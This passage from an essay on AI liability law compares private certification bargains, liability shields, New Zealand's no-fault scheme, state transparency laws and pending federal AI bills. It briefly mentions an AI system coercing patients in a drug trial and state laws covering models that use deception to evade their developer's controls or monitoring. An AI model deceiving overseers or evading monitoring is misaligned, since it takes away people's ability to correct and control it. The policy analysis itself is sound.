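Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House, has proposed a bargain that tests this idea. In "A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence" (2025), he suggests that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that opt in. In return, those developers would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models.

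Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Under Ball's bargain, her family could sue the criminal, who may be penniless or impossible to find. They could not sue the developer, even if it had carelessly left out an obvious safeguard. The public gets the benefit of certification and the developer gets immunity, but the family loses its claim and receives nothing in return. Workers' compensation also took away the right to sue, but it paid the injured workers. A fund for victims of misuse would make the bargain much fairer to them.

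In Ball's defence, the immunity covers only misuse, where a victim's claim against the developer is often doubtful even without the immunity because somebody else chose to do the harm. The patients in Weil's drug trial could still sue, because no customer told the system to coerce them. Ball is also not hostile to tort law in general. Ball's (2025) draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, is meant to "clarify and reinforce the common law" and would create a three-year national learning period to avoid a patchwork of precautionary state rules.

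Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill, the RISE Act, would instead give developers a conditional shield from liability in exchange for publishing information about how a model was trained and what it is meant to do (VentureBeat 2025). This would help reduce concealment, because developers would gain by disclosing. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a conditional shield gives a company less reason to do more than the conditions require, so safety practices could stop improving while people are only beginning to understand what works. They also think a broad, unconditional shield would be a mistake.

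Other proposals preserve existing claims. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill (2026) would not displace negligence, product liability or regulators' powers. It would allow class actions and stop developers from forcing people into private arbitration. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a blueprint for governing frontier AI, argues that holding developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket protection, would give their other obligations consequences. It also notes that the blueprint states this as a single principle and leaves others to write a workable standard.

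New Zealand has gone much further than Ball or Lummis. Since 1974, a public scheme has paid for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and people whose injuries it covers cannot sue for compensation. A cyclist hit by a driverless car there would receive treatment and most of her lost earnings without proving anything about the software. She could not make the company compensate her, but this would trouble Keating mainly if allowing lawsuits would have kept her safer.

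But New Zealand kept one kind of injury suit, for exemplary damages (the local term for punitive damages). The cyclist could still bring one if the company had hurt her deliberately or had consciously run an outrageous risk. Corrective justice can hardly explain these suits, though it explains the abolished suits for compensation better than any other part of injury law. Zipursky's theory fits the surviving suits rather better, because they let the victim of an especially bad wrong respond to it in court. Neither the scheme nor these suits would make a company pay for endangering people it had not hurt.

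### State laws and federal bills

American states have mostly chosen transparency. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

Two of them are now law. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. California's definition of those risks, which Ramakrishnan quotes, includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Each state's attorney general enforces its law,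 with penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeated violations in New York.

Neither law gives injured people a new right to damages or stops them from suing for negligence. A plaintiff could use a developer's failure to follow its own published plan as evidence against it. But the developer writes the plan, and $1 million is a small sum to a company worth $50 billion. These laws therefore do only a little about concealment.

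The state laws do reach some dangers that tort law misses. They require developers to report certain serious incidents, most of which involve an actual death, injury or loss. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that they also cover a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. A negligence court can do nothing about such an event unless it injures somebody. The Great American AI Act, a draft that members of Congress circulated in 2026, did not require actual harm in its definition of an incident, but it left out deception, which was the first sign of trouble in Weil's drug trial.

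Congress has also changed direction on whether federal rules should displace state law. The Great American AI Act would have overridden some state laws on frontier developers but spared laws of "general applicability", as Samp and colleagues explain. That phrase would ordinarily cover the duty of care that everyone owes. Sponsors from both parties introduced its successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation says that version would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington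 block unsafe models*, 2026).

By December, the three main proposals had dropped this idea. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of them would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Other main features |
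|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, developer liability and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI draft does the most to address concealment, because government evaluators would test systems before a company used them, even internally. The evaluators would not have to rely on the developer's account or on an auditor who wanted the developer's business. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative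 Sara Jacobs, one of the draft's sponsors, promised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

A corrective justice theorist who also wanted to prevent catastrophes might find this division of labour attractive. Evaluators would deal with dangers that had not yet hurt anyone, and people injured by a model could sue for their own injuries but not for the risk to others. The theorists' support for the liability rule would depend on whether it made developers pay even when they had taken every reasonable precaution. Sie would object if it did, while Huberman thinks a company should answer for the wrongful acts of a machine it deploys.

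A government approval scheme can still weaken victims' claims, even if Congress does not set out to abolish them. A developer would tell the jury that federal evaluators had tested its system and let the release go ahead. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts normally treat obeying safety rules as evidence of reasonable care, not as a complete defence. But a jury could find that evidence very persuasive.

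Whether regulatory approval bars a tort claim can depend on the wording of the statute, as two Supreme Court cases on medical products show. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst inside a patient during heart treatment. The Court held that the federal statute on medical devices barred his state tort claims because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court upheld damages for a woman who lost part of an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, although the same agency had approved the drug's label. Congress had included a clause displacing state requirements in the law on devices but not in the law on prescription drugs. Anyone who thinks victims are owed redress should want an AI licensing law to state explicitly that approval does not end victims' right to sue.

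The political position is unsettled. The SAFE AI draft has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, was at odds with much of his party and the White House when he called for new AI rules and developer liability in the autumn. Yet in practice the administration has moved some way towards regulation. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also say that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

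If the SAFE AI draft became law, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the draft's other measures would not take effect for 18 months.
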